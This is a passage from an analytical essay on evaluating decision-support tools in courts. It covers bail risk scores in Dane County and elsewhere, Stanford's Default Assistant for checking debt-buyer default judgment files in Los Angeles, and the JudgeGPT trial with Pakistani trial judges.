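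These large gains assume that the model decides every case. Rambachan later analyzed the same data and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes was a clear improvement. Whether replacing all of their decisions was also better depended on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime. Neither analysis shows what judges would do if they were free to reject the model's advice.

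### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment by showing it to commissioners in a randomly chosen half of first hearings and withholding it in the rest.

Randomising avoids much of the selective-label problem. Suppose each half contains about 500 people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Commissioners give a signature bond to 400 of these people in the half without advice, but to only 380 in the half with it. The advice must then have caused about 20 more needless cash bail orders, though nobody can tell which people received them.

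Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The table compares the commissioners' decisions with the tool's recommendations, which the researchers calculated for every case.

| Recommendation and decision | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
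| Tool chose cash bail, commissioner a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool chose a signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

Commissioners agreed with the tool's advice 70% of the time when they had not seen it, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the advice followed it. A high rate of agreement can therefore be a poor guide to a tool's influence, especially if the tool nearly always gives the same advice. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that the city's tool recommended release without conditions such as bail in 88% of cases from 2021 to 2023.

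In Dane County, the advice did not significantly change how often commissioners set needless cash bail, or how often they gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or got arrested again. The same was true within each racial group and for men and women separately.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, reached a similar conclusion. Commissioners did respond to the scores. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the advice and 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of people in the group with advice were involved in new criminal activity before their cases ended, against 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly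 either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. In Dane County, the scores were poor at separating risky people from safe ones. Cash bail also seemed to change few people's behaviour, since only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could hardly have reduced crime through bail decisions. They could still have spared reliable people from paying, so the scores' weakness also matters.

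### When judges override the advice

A judge who overrides a risk score may know something the tool does not, or may be making a mistake. Angelova and colleagues tried to tell these apart in a city where the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. They compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for being more lenient. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for instance, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again had the tool released the 70% with the lowest scores.

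On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random ones.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts outside the formula. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that a court officer had noted. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges stressed mental health, drug use and money. The study included only 62 judges,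 so the better group had about six members, too few to show reliably what good judges do.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have set needless cash bail more often than the commissioners did. The two places had different tools and judges, and the comparisons also differed. In Dane County hearings where commissioners did not get the tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases and commissioners set it in 25.2%. A tool that recommends cash bail more often will usually also recommend it needlessly more often, even if it ranks defendants well. Such a court might do better to change the tool's cut-off than to scrap the score.

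Risk scores are harder to evaluate in sentencing, because judges may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Virginia introduced a score in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Judges often departed from the recommendations, and a defendant's age, marital status, job and race all helped to predict when. Some departures may reflect legitimate aims other than preventing crime, but Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which is harder to defend.

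Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. In the simulation, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending was slightly higher. The reoffending estimate assumes that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score, so the selective-label objection applies to it.

Advice can also affect a judge without improving the judge's predictions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. These results fit the idea that advice changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation is partly protected from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations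 When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found a similar pattern. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior, with little change in misconduct by defendants.

### Lessons for language models

The most useful lesson is to test the judge and the tool together. In the car-accident experiment, GPT-5 applied the law more consistently than 61 federal judges, but this does not show that those judges would have decided better with its help. To test that, a court would need to provide the model's advice in some cases and withhold it in others, as Dane County did with its risk score. Without the second group, the court could easily conclude that the advice had influenced a judge who would have made the same decision anyway.

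The finding that risk scores had little effect on decisions is much less likely to carry over to AI-drafted judgments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges leaned too heavily on the scores (automation bias), and in Virginia the scores' influence faded over time. But a judge can ignore a score without extra work, whereas rejecting a drafted judgment means writing another one. A draft also gives reasons, which may persuade the judge even when they are wrong.

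Language models can also use more information. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3 to make the bail decisions from the same recorded facts as the Public Safety Assessment, and it too was harsher than the commissioners. Llama 3 is now badly outdated, but a better model might not do much better with so few facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence on whether machine learning beats older methods on data of this kind. A model that reads the whole file could use some of the information that used to belong to U, such as an employer's letter offering the defendant a job. It could also pick up more noise, as the GPT models did when the order of the evidence affected their ratings of guilt.

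Unlike bail decisions, most legal decisions have no later outcome to check them against, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. A released defendant either comes back to court or does not, but nothing that happens later will show whether a café owed a builder £8,000. A test of AI-drafted judgments would therefore have to rely on experts to grade the decisions, and the experts may disagree about the right answer.

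## Checking case files against legal requirements in Los Angeles

Several people can check whether a court file contains a signed declaration, or a statement showing when somebody last made a payment, and mostly agree on the answer. Checking paperwork is therefore much easier to grade than most of a judge's work. Researchers at Stanford University worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, to build an AI tool called the Default Assistant. It checks debt collectors' requests for judgment in cases where the person sued never answered the claim. The researchers then compared people who used the tool with people who did not.

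### Judgments that nobody contests

A default judgment is an order against a defendant who has not responded. If the café had ignored the builder's claim, nobody would have told the court about the cracked tiles. California Courts' *What to expect if you default in a debt case* explains that a creditor must wait at least 30 days after delivering the court papers before asking for a default judgment. If the court grants it, the creditor may be able to take the money from the defendant's wages or bank account.

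Many of these claims come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. *More Paper in California* (Aneja, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) describes how a buyer typically gets a spreadsheet of names, balances and dates, with few original documents. Debts often change hands several times, and each sale can add errors or lose records. The last buyer may then sue the wrong person, ask for the wrong amount, or sue over a debt that is too old to enforce.

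A California law against this took effect in 2014. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a court may not give a debt buyer a default judgment unless the buyer files business records to prove certain facts, with a sworn declaration that the records are authentic. The section on complaints, also on FindLaw, lists those facts, which include the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, the date of default or last payment, the debtor's last known address, and the name of every company that has bought the debt since.

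Aneja and colleagues studied 1.6 million California cases and estimated that the law cut debt buyers' rate of default judgments by 7 percentage points compared with original lenders, whom it does not cover. But courts kept granting judgments that the law forbids. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Practice and Procedure* (2017) proposed a special request form listing every requirement, because the state's attorney general had found large numbers of such judgments. The form came into use in 2018. Two years later, the Center for Responsible Lending examined a sample of cases from California's ten largest counties and found that almost one in four default judgments lacked the minimum documents.

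Courts miss these defects partly because defendants rarely point them out. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff must find any problems themselves in as many as 30,000 requests a year. The Stanford team estimated from caseloads and staffing that the court's research attorneys, who check the requests, spend an average of about four minutes on each. In that time, they must check more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages. Stanford's Rhode Center, which helped build the tool, calls the court a national leader for having staff make these checks at all.

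The workload is likely to grow. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that debt claims rose rapidly nationwide in 2025. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor on the team behind the tool, says in The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that technology has made it profitable to sue over smaller debts.

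### How often the court got it wrong

To measure the problem, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted default judgment to debt buyers. Three law students independently checked each file, using guidelines the team had written with the court's judges and attorneys. The team treated the majority's answer as correct. A student spent 14 minutes on a file on average, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys spent.

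The audit found that the court should have refused 4% of the judgments outright, for reasons such as the buyer suing too late or not proving who owned the debt. In 10%, the buyer's final request did not match its original claim, and the court should have reduced the sum. Another 32% had smaller errors that the buyer should have had to correct first, such as an address that no record supported.

Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may grant over a thousand erroneous judgments a year. Refusing 4% of 30,000 requests would mean 1,200 refusals, but the 4% comes from only seven or eight cases out of 188, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that. Many of the defendants in those cases may also have owed the money. The audit shows that the buyer had not proved its claim as the law requires. That is a good reason to refuse judgment, but it does not show that the debt was false.

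The team picked 92 of the 188 cases from requests for judgment, without first checking whether the court had granted them. It had granted all 92, although six had a defect serious enough for refusal. So the attorneys' review seems to have stopped very few bad claims, at least on the points the audit covered.

The audit's own answers are not perfect. Before the majority vote, pairs of students agreed on 88% to 100% of files, depending on the requirement. But most files meet most requirements, so two careless students who passed everything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning that people agree no more often than chance and 1 that they always agree. It was 0.50 for the balance of the debt, which is moderate, and 0.77 for the debtor's address. A third opinion helps, but some of the "errors" the team counted, first for the court and later for the tool,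 are probably disputable.

### From scanned pages to a recommendation

The Default Assistant checks seven legal requirements, each of which the team divided into smaller questions. A file that fails one of the smaller questions fails the whole requirement. For each question, the tool works through these steps:

1. Software converts the scanned pages into text and keeps the layout of tables. It does this once for the whole file.
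2. A search picks out the pages closest in meaning to the question. To make this possible, the software has stored each page with a list of numbers that represents its content, and pages about similar things have similar numbers. The search returns four or ten pages, depending on the requirement.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, copies out the sentences and tables that bear on the question.
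4. Ordinary software looks for each of these quotations in the original file, allowing for differences in spacing and small slips. When it finds the passage, it replaces the model's copy with the exact original. When it does not, it discards the quotation.
5. GPT-4.1 receives the surviving quotations and recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

The reviewer can click on a citation to open the original page with the passage highlighted, and then makes the decision.

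The Default Assistant finds its evidence before it writes anything, whereas many AI systems write an answer and its citations together, or write the answer first and look for support afterwards. Worledge and colleagues chose this citation-first design because earlier research had found that it led to fewer unsupported statements. Step 4 also makes it very hard for an invented quotation to reach the reviewer. The tool still has the usual weaknesses of retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4.1 can misread a passage, and the search can miss a page, though that was rare in the 20 cases the team used to develop the tool.

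GPT-4.1 got only half the answers right in Posner and Saran's car-accident experiment. It did far better here, probably because lawyers had already divided the legal requirements into small questions about what a document contains. A newer model would very likely do even better.

### One check, from the claim to the decision

Under FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, a creditor normally has four years to sue on a written contract or a credit account. The Default Assistant counts the four years from the last payment. It checks whether the debt buyer's claim gives a date for that payment, whether the sworn records support the date, and whether the buyer sued in time.

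A screenshot from the study shows the first of these questions. The claim lists the last payment as 4 December 2022, and the tool recommends "Satisfied" and quotes the sentence containing that date. Suppose the buyer sued on 10 June 2024. If the payment date is right, the buyer still had about two and a half years left to sue.

The tool next searches the records attached to the sworn declaration. It finds an account statement that shows the last payment on 4 December 2019, three years earlier than the buyer claimed. It recommends "Not Satisfied" and quotes the statement. Counting from that payment, the four-year limit ran out in December 2023, six months before the buyer sued, so the tool also flags the claim as late.

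A court attorney now has to decide whether the flag is right. The software may have misread a blurred digit, which the attorney can check in seconds on the highlighted page. The search may also have missed a payment in 2022 that appears on a later statement. To rule that out, the attorney has to read the remaining statements, because the tool cannot point to a page that proves there was no such payment. If there is no later payment, the judge should refuse the judgment.

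### Sixty-six law students

To test the tool, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. All the students received 80 minutes of training, which an attorney from the court helped design. Each student then reviewed 12 real files and had up to ten minutes per file. Both groups used a website with the same requirements and documents, but only the group with the tool saw its recommendations and citations. If time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied.

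The analysis compares 204 pairs of reviews, one from each group. Sixty-six students with 12 files each would have produced 792 reviews, and Worledge and colleagues do not explain why they used only 408.

With the tool, the students' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. The study's headline figure of 6.0% is this gain relative to the starting accuracy. The students also spent 12.8 fewer seconds on each requirement, or 25.9% less time. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Pew Charitable Trusts gives larger figures, 53% fewer errors and 33% less time, but these were the best results for single requirements in an earlier version of the study.

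The researchers also ran the tool alone on the same files, to see how much of its advantage the students had managed to use. They call their measure amplification:

(T − H) / |DA − H|

T is the accuracy of students with the tool, H is the accuracy of students without it, and DA is the accuracy of the Default Assistant alone. The numerator is the students' gain from using the tool, and the denominator is the gap between the tool alone and the unassisted students. For the debtor's address, the gain was about 7 points and the gap about 4, and the unrounded figures give a ratio of 1.88. The tool alone was more accurate than the unassisted students on every requirement, so a ratio above 1 means that students with the tool did better than the tool alone. A ratio of 1 means the two did equally well, 0 means the students gained nothing from the tool, and a negative ratio means it made them less accurate.

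| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool | Amplification | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved and claim in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 1.17 | 34% |
| Balance at write-off proved | 86% | 94% | 95% | 1.06 | 30% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% | 1.88 | 31% |
| Later owners of the debt proved | 88% | 92% | 93% | 1.38 | 18% |
| Contract or account statement included | 95% | 96% | 98% | 3.00 | 7% |
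| Sworn declaration included | 97% | 98% | 99% | 2.00 | 30% |
| Request no higher than original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% | 0.17 | 24% |

The accuracy gains are statistically significant only in the first three rows, where the students made 47%, 62% and 48% fewer errors with the tool. The time savings are significant for every requirement except the later owners of the debt and the contract or statement.

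For each of the first three requirements, the reviewer has to find one fact, such as a date or an address, somewhere in dozens of pages, but can recognise it at once when somebody points to it. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks where checking an answer is quicker than finding it. Seeing the documents quickly helps less with the requirement to prove who has owned the debt, because the reviewer must follow a series of sales and notice if one is missing. The contract or statement is usually in one predictable place, so there was little search time to save.

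### Which mistakes the tool prevented

An accuracy score gives equal weight to two very different mistakes. Passing a defective claim harms the defendant, while rejecting a sound one takes up the debt buyer's and the court's time. Worledge and colleagues publish enough detail to separate the two. Each group made 1,428 decisions across all seven requirements. Based on the published rates, about 167 of the students' decisions were wrong without the tool and about 91 with it.

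| Mistake | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a requirement that the file met | about 145 | about 77 |
| Passed a requirement that the file failed | about 22 | about 14 |

So roughly nine-tenths of the improvement came from rejecting fewer sound filings. This is useful because a needless rejection means more paperwork and another review. But the project's main purpose is to protect people from judgments that the law forbids, and there is less evidence that it helps with this.

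Students with the tool caught nine of the 11 gravest defects, which should rule out judgment, and students without it caught eight. Those with the tool caught 12 of the 19 defects involving the debtor's address, one fewer than those without it. Both groups missed three of the six cases in which the buyer had not proved who owned the debt. None of these differences is large enough to show whether the tool helps or harms.

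The numbers are so small that a few cases can reverse a result. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, an earlier version of the study with a slightly different set of files, found that students with the tool caught fewer errors in the debt balance than students without it, but in the later version they caught more.

The clearest gain for defendants is in the last row of the earlier table. When a buyer had asked for more than its original claim allowed, students with the tool noticed in 17 of 18 cases, compared with 11 without it. They also wrongly rejected about five more sound requests, so the table shows almost no change in overall accuracy. A court that cares more about avoiding overcharging defendants than about sending a few requests back would consider this one of the tool's best results.

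### What the person added

Amplification was above 1 for six of the seven requirements, but this is weaker evidence that people and AI work best together than the ratios suggest. When the gap between the tool and the unassisted students is small, a tiny change produces a large ratio. For the requirement with the highest ratio, 3.00, the tool alone made about two fewer mistakes out of 204 than the unassisted students, and students with the tool made about six fewer.

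Across all the requirements, the published figures imply that students alone made about 167 mistakes, the tool alone 106, and students using the tool 91. Most of the improvement was therefore available from the tool without human review. The students removed about 15 more mistakes, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that this extra gain was statistically significant.

The students corrected most of the tool's mistakes. They also followed some wrong recommendations in cases that students without the tool had judged correctly. These errors are the most worrying kind because the advice caused them, but they were few, and correct advice prevented more mistakes than wrong advice caused. The result supports giving the tool to a person who would otherwise work alone. It does not settle whether a person's review makes the tool's results much more accurate, so the case for keeping an attorney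 in charge has to rest partly on other grounds, such as the judge's duty to decide.

### Students in a classroom and attorneys in a court

Law students were a reasonable choice, since many become clerks and the court is considering giving this work to clerks. But the students had only just learned the task, and a court attorney who has handled hundreds of these files may know which buyers' statements tend to be wrong. Such an attorney might gain less from the tool or spot its mistakes more easily. The students also used the tool for only one session, whereas an attorney might stop opening the citations after three months of mostly correct recommendations.

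Time pressure also differs between the study and the court. The tool saved students 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half per file, but they still needed a little over four minutes per file, roughly what the court's attorneys spend now. The court may therefore save little time, but it could get more accurate reviews in the same four minutes, which would matter more to defendants.

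The list of requirements may have been as important as the AI. Both groups of students had one on screen, so the trial cannot show how much it helped. The court does not use a standard checklist of this kind. Students with a checklist, ten minutes and no AI caught eight of the 11 gravest defects, while the court had caught none of the six such defects in its 92 requests. The comparison is rough because the files and circumstances differed, but it suggests that a printed checklist and a few more minutes might catch many of the worst claims. Spending six more minutes on each of 30,000 requests would take 3,000 hours a year, but the court could adopt the checklist now at almost no cost.

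Students without the tool rejected too many sound filings, but the court had the opposite problem and rejected hardly any filings. Although the tool made students less suspicious, it might make busy attorneys more suspicious by showing them defects they would have missed. That would be better for defendants than the trial's results, but only a test with the attorneys can show whether it happens.

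### Fairness and repeated errors

Worledge and colleagues also tested whether the tool treated defendants differently based on their names. In 155 files, they replaced the defendant's name throughout with names common among Asian, Black, Hispanic and white women and men, and ran each file eight times. The tool's average accuracy differed by at most 0.76 percentage points between the groups they compared. They also used a statistical test to rule out average differences of more than 2 points.

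This result is reassuring about names, and it makes sense for questions about dates and balances. The test did not change addresses or spending records, which can also hint at a person's background. It also did not cover the students who used the tool. As with risk scores, the tool could be equally accurate across groups but make different kinds of mistakes in each.

Errors that affect one company's paperwork could do more damage. *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (Schwartz, 2026), a legal commentary that favours such tools, warns that a mistake in a court-wide system can recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake. This matters in debt collection because a few companies file so many claims. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that, in the four states with data, one debt buyer filed 23% of all debt cases in 2025. If the tool misread the layout of that company's statements, it could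 make the same mistake in thousands of cases. A court could look for such errors by checking a random sample of each large filer's cases by hand, including cases the tool had passed.

The tool also needs updating when the law changes. Some of the court's judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, which here means records from people who do not testify. The team built the tool so that one requirement can be changed without rewriting the rest, but someone must still make and test each change. Worledge and colleagues accept that this work could make the court slower to change its rules.

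Even a perfect version of the tool would be limited, because the debt buyer supplies nearly everything in the file. The tool can detect contradictions between the buyer's documents, but if they all agree on something false, it would miss that a thief opened the account in the defendant's name or that the court papers went to a flat the defendant left years ago.

### The trial still to come

The next step is a test in the court itself. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced new funding in August to pilot and evaluate the Default Assistant and other tools there. *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, by the project's funder, Stanford Impact Labs, specifies that the tool will assist the court's attorneys, not replace them. The team has not yet published results from the courthouse. The court has also been trying out another AI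 product, Learned Hand, since February 2026. CalMatters describes it as a tool for drafting orders and research memos, so its results will not show whether the Default Assistant works.

Worledge and colleagues plan to follow the court's use of the tool for a year. That would provide many more examples of serious defects than the 11 in the student trial. If the audit's 4% is about right, there would be roughly 1,200 among 30,000 requests, enough to measure whether attorneys with the tool refuse more of the claims they are legally required to refuse. The researchers also hope the tool could help with evictions, where staff have to compare leases and rent records, but they have tested it only on debts.

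## Research and drafting help for trial judges in Pakistan

Trial judges in Pakistan got a much broader assistant than the Los Angeles tool, which answers a fixed list of questions about one kind of file. Their chatbot, JudgeGPT, can look up case law, summarise documents and draft judgments. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a trial of it with 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges. They built JudgeGPT themselves with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges.

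Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, while England and Wales have 30. In 2024 its courts had 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in the trial courts. Some judges were already using public chatbots. Blavatnik School of Government's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (2026) mentions a juvenile bail case from 2023 in which a court used AI informally. But these chatbots often invented Pakistani case law, as Mehmood explains in Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a reprint of an IEEE Spectrum article.

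### From a question to a footnoted answer

Suppose a judge asks JudgeGPT whether a landlord can evict a tenant for subletting. The system works through these steps:

1. It turns the question into search terms, such as "eviction", "tenant" and "subletting".
2. It searches a library of 129,235 documents, made up of 128,292 court opinions from 1900 to 2024 and 943 statutes. The library stores each document as a series of passages about two pages long, which overlap slightly so that a sentence near a break keeps its context.
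3. A standard formula called BM25 ranks the passages by how well their words match the search terms, and rare words count for more than common ones. The system keeps the top ten passages, or roughly 20 pages.
4. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family receives the question, the ten passages and a set of instructions that the judge cannot see or change. These tell the model to help a Pakistani judge with research, summaries, drafting and translation, to rely on the passages and current Pakistani law, and to "make sure to only cite cases given to you".
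5. The model writes an answer with footnotes, and the judge can click on a footnote to read the source.

This is retrieval-augmented generation with a keyword search, whereas the Los Angeles tool searches by meaning. Keyword search works well when a judge knows the legal term or statute number, but a search for "subletting" can miss the leading case if it says only that the tenant "parted with possession". The ten passages may also include a court's summary of one side's argument but not the page where the court rejected it.

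The footnotes make answers easier to check, but they do not guarantee that the answers are right. The model can also use what it learned in training, and a statement from that source may have no footnote. JudgeGPT's main protection against invented cases is an instruction, which the model can fail to follow, whereas in Los Angeles ordinary software discards any quotation it cannot find in the file.

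Ash, one of JudgeGPT's builders, argues plausibly that connecting a model to a search tool does more to prevent hallucinations than making the model more intelligent. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to "trust-but-verify", according to Nukta's *Use of AI in courts*, and cited research in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its legal answers. JudgeGPT probably hallucinates less often because it has a library to search, but nobody has published its hallucination rate.

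### Three weeks of evening classes

Before the study, only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with any large language model. The researchers therefore designed a course with the academy, which Ash taught over Zoom. It had six lectures over three weeks, each from 7:30 to 9:00 in the evening, plus five home assignments and a final project.

The lectures explained how language models work and showed examples of good and bad answers. Judges then practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT. In these exercises they had to check the answers against the source material, including whether the cited cases existed. The course recommended the tool for improving and summarising text, where the judge already has the original for comparison. It warned against asking legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent, because the model is more likely to make things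 up and the judge has more to verify.

The trial had three arms:

| Arm | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The technology and law course also had six lectures, on subjects such as legal search tools, machine learning and bias in AI, but it did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT. Giving this course to the control group was a good choice, because otherwise any difference between the groups might have come from the attention and encouragement of taking a course.

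Judges with targeted training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with generic training. Forty weeks after getting access, they had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while judges with generic training had sent fewer than 50. The gap over the whole study was larger, at 212 prompts to 25, but many judges in the targeted group had access for almost a year longer.

The arms were less comparable than they appear in the table. A 2024 design document, also titled *Courts of Tomorrow*, explains how the researchers assigned the judges. The first 979 to register all got JudgeGPT and the targeted course, and only their start date, early 2024 or that September, was random. The researchers randomly divided only the 580 later registrants among the three arms, assigning 218 to targeted training. The later registrants were less confident in their legal research and used online legal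 resources less, so some of the fourfold gap could reflect keener judges signing up first.

Mehmood and colleagues do not report prompts separately for the 218 later registrants, but they do report survey answers on whether these judges used AI at least weekly. Across the whole trial, targeted training raised the share who did by 13 percentage points, from 55% in the control group. Among the later registrants, the increase was 8 points with targeted training and 7 with generic training, and neither was statistically significant. This comparison may understate what the course can do, since 71 of the 218 never received an account because they did not complete a required survey. Even so, the evidence that training makes judges use AI more is weaker than the fourfold figure implies.

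The number of judges and other account holders who logged in each month also fell, from a peak of 692 in March 2025 to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 accounts. Some may have moved to newer chatbots, which are much more capable than GPT-4.

### What the judges asked for

The judges used the researchers' own platform, so the researchers could read their prompts. A language model sorted the conversations by task. The shares below are averages across 805 judges, and the examples paraphrase real prompts.

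| Task | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal question | 40% | Must a plaintiff appear in person to file a new family case? |
| Improving existing text | 17% | Fix the grammar in this judgment |
| Writing new text | 15% | Rewrite this order to follow a 2023 ruling from Peshawar |
| Finding statutes or cases | 12% | Find judgments where the location of a property is in dispute |
| Advice on the outcome | 8% | Which of two brothers should win a fight over a family business? |
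| Summarising or questioning a document | 4% | Summarise this High Court order |
| Other | 5% | How can I become Chief Justice? |

Judges most often asked general legal questions, which the course had warned against. Targeted training did reduce these questions and increase requests to improve or summarise text, which suggests that judges took the warning seriously.

The researchers also had the model label what each judge was trying to achieve. On average, judges sought information in 55% of their conversations, and in 17% they asked JudgeGPT to carry out a decision they had already made, such as writing an order to acquit. Another 18% fell under "Substantive AI Delegation", where the judge supplied the facts or a document and left JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, work out the reasoning or write the opinion. One judge asked whether to grant bail to a man accused of smuggling whose name an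 investigator had added to the case. The judge in the brothers' dispute set out each man's story and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is true of most conversations, but almost one in five were exceptions, which is a lot when the task is deciding who goes to jail. If that share held for all 135,021 conversations up to May 2026, about 24,000 would be exceptions, though some were probably coursework. The logs also don't record what judges did with the answers. One judge might ask for a view on bail, read the file and reach the opposite conclusion, while another might ask a seemingly harmless question about bail law and decide the case based on the answer.

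Some of the labels may also be wrong. The model had only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies, and the lawyers who later checked the AI's grading of judgments did not check these labels.

Training seems to have made judges more likely to decide first and then ask JudgeGPT to write up the result. According to Telkom University's reprint, it also lowered the proportion of requests that delegated inappropriately. But trained judges used JudgeGPT about four times as much, so that proportion would have had to fall by three-quarters to keep the number of inappropriate requests from rising. Nothing in the study suggests a fall of that size. A court that trains its judges to use AI well should still expect more inappropriate requests overall, because the judges will use it more.

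### Counting the extra cases

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts. For each district, they divided the number of judges assigned to the first targeted course, in March 2024, by the number of judges working there in 2023. They then tested whether districts with a higher share had a bigger increase in resolved cases in 2024, relative to the three previous years. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for some districts always resolving more cases than others, and for changes that add the same number of resolved cases in every district.

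They estimated that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if all its judges were in the first targeted course. In the median district, about 20% were:

9,239 × 0.20 ≈ 1,848 extra cases

1,848 ÷ 29,200 ≈ 6.3%

The average district resolves 29,200 cases a year, but a few very large courts pull this average up, and the median is 11,731. For a district at the median, 1,848 extra cases would be a 16% increase.

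The estimate implies that each trained judge resolved about a third more cases, not 6.3% more. The average district has about 20 judges, so a 20% share means four trained judges. Dividing the 1,848 extra cases a year by four gives 462 per trained judge, or 38.5 a month, on top of the roughly 115 a month that judges had been deciding.

That is a very large effect for a tool the judges used so little. From March to August 2024, when the first group had JudgeGPT and the second was still waiting for it, each account sent about 27 prompts a month, including coursework. For the estimate to be right, each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra resolved case on average. This is possible, because a judge could reuse one good draft order in dozens of similar cases, and the course may have encouraged judges to use other chatbots as well. But the true effect is probably much smaller.

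The district comparison could have exaggerated the effect in several ways. Volunteers were chosen at random for the first course, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. For example, a senior judge determined to clear a district's backlog might urge colleagues both to sign up for the course and to hear more cases. That district would then have many trained judges and many extra resolved cases even if JudgeGPT did nothing. A second group of 492 judges got the tool and the course in September 2024, and the 2024 totals include their work even though the share of trained judges excludes them.

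Pakistan's district courts closed 3.30 million cases in 2023 and 4.96 million in 2024, an unusual rise of 50%. The method subtracts the same number of extra cases from every district, although in such a year a big court would normally gain far more than a small one. If the big courts where closures grew fastest happened to have more trained judges, the estimates would wrongly include some of that growth in JudgeGPT's effect. Comparing percentage changes would reduce this problem, but the published estimates use numbers of cases.

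Either the data or the table that summarises them also seems to contain a mistake. In the table, the share of trained judges has an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, but a share cannot be greater than 1. The text gives the standard deviation of the share as 0.20, while the table gives 4.888. The mistake may be only in the table. If it is also in the data behind the main estimate, a few districts could be distorting the result, and the calculation for a 20% share would be wrong.

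Some of the researchers' checks support a real effect. Districts with more trained judges had not been pulling ahead before 2024. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out any one region or used the number of trained judges in place of the share. Judges did not report working longer hours. Still, all these checks rely on the same single year of results after the training.

Case numbers were not originally one of the trial's main outcomes. In May 2024, *Courts of Tomorrow* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), the public record of the researchers' plans, listed them as a secondary outcome to study "if and when it becomes available". By November, an update had dropped them from the summary of what the trial would measure. Researchers register their plans so that they cannot pick the most flattering result afterwards, but that worry is mild here because they had said from the start that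 they wanted these figures.

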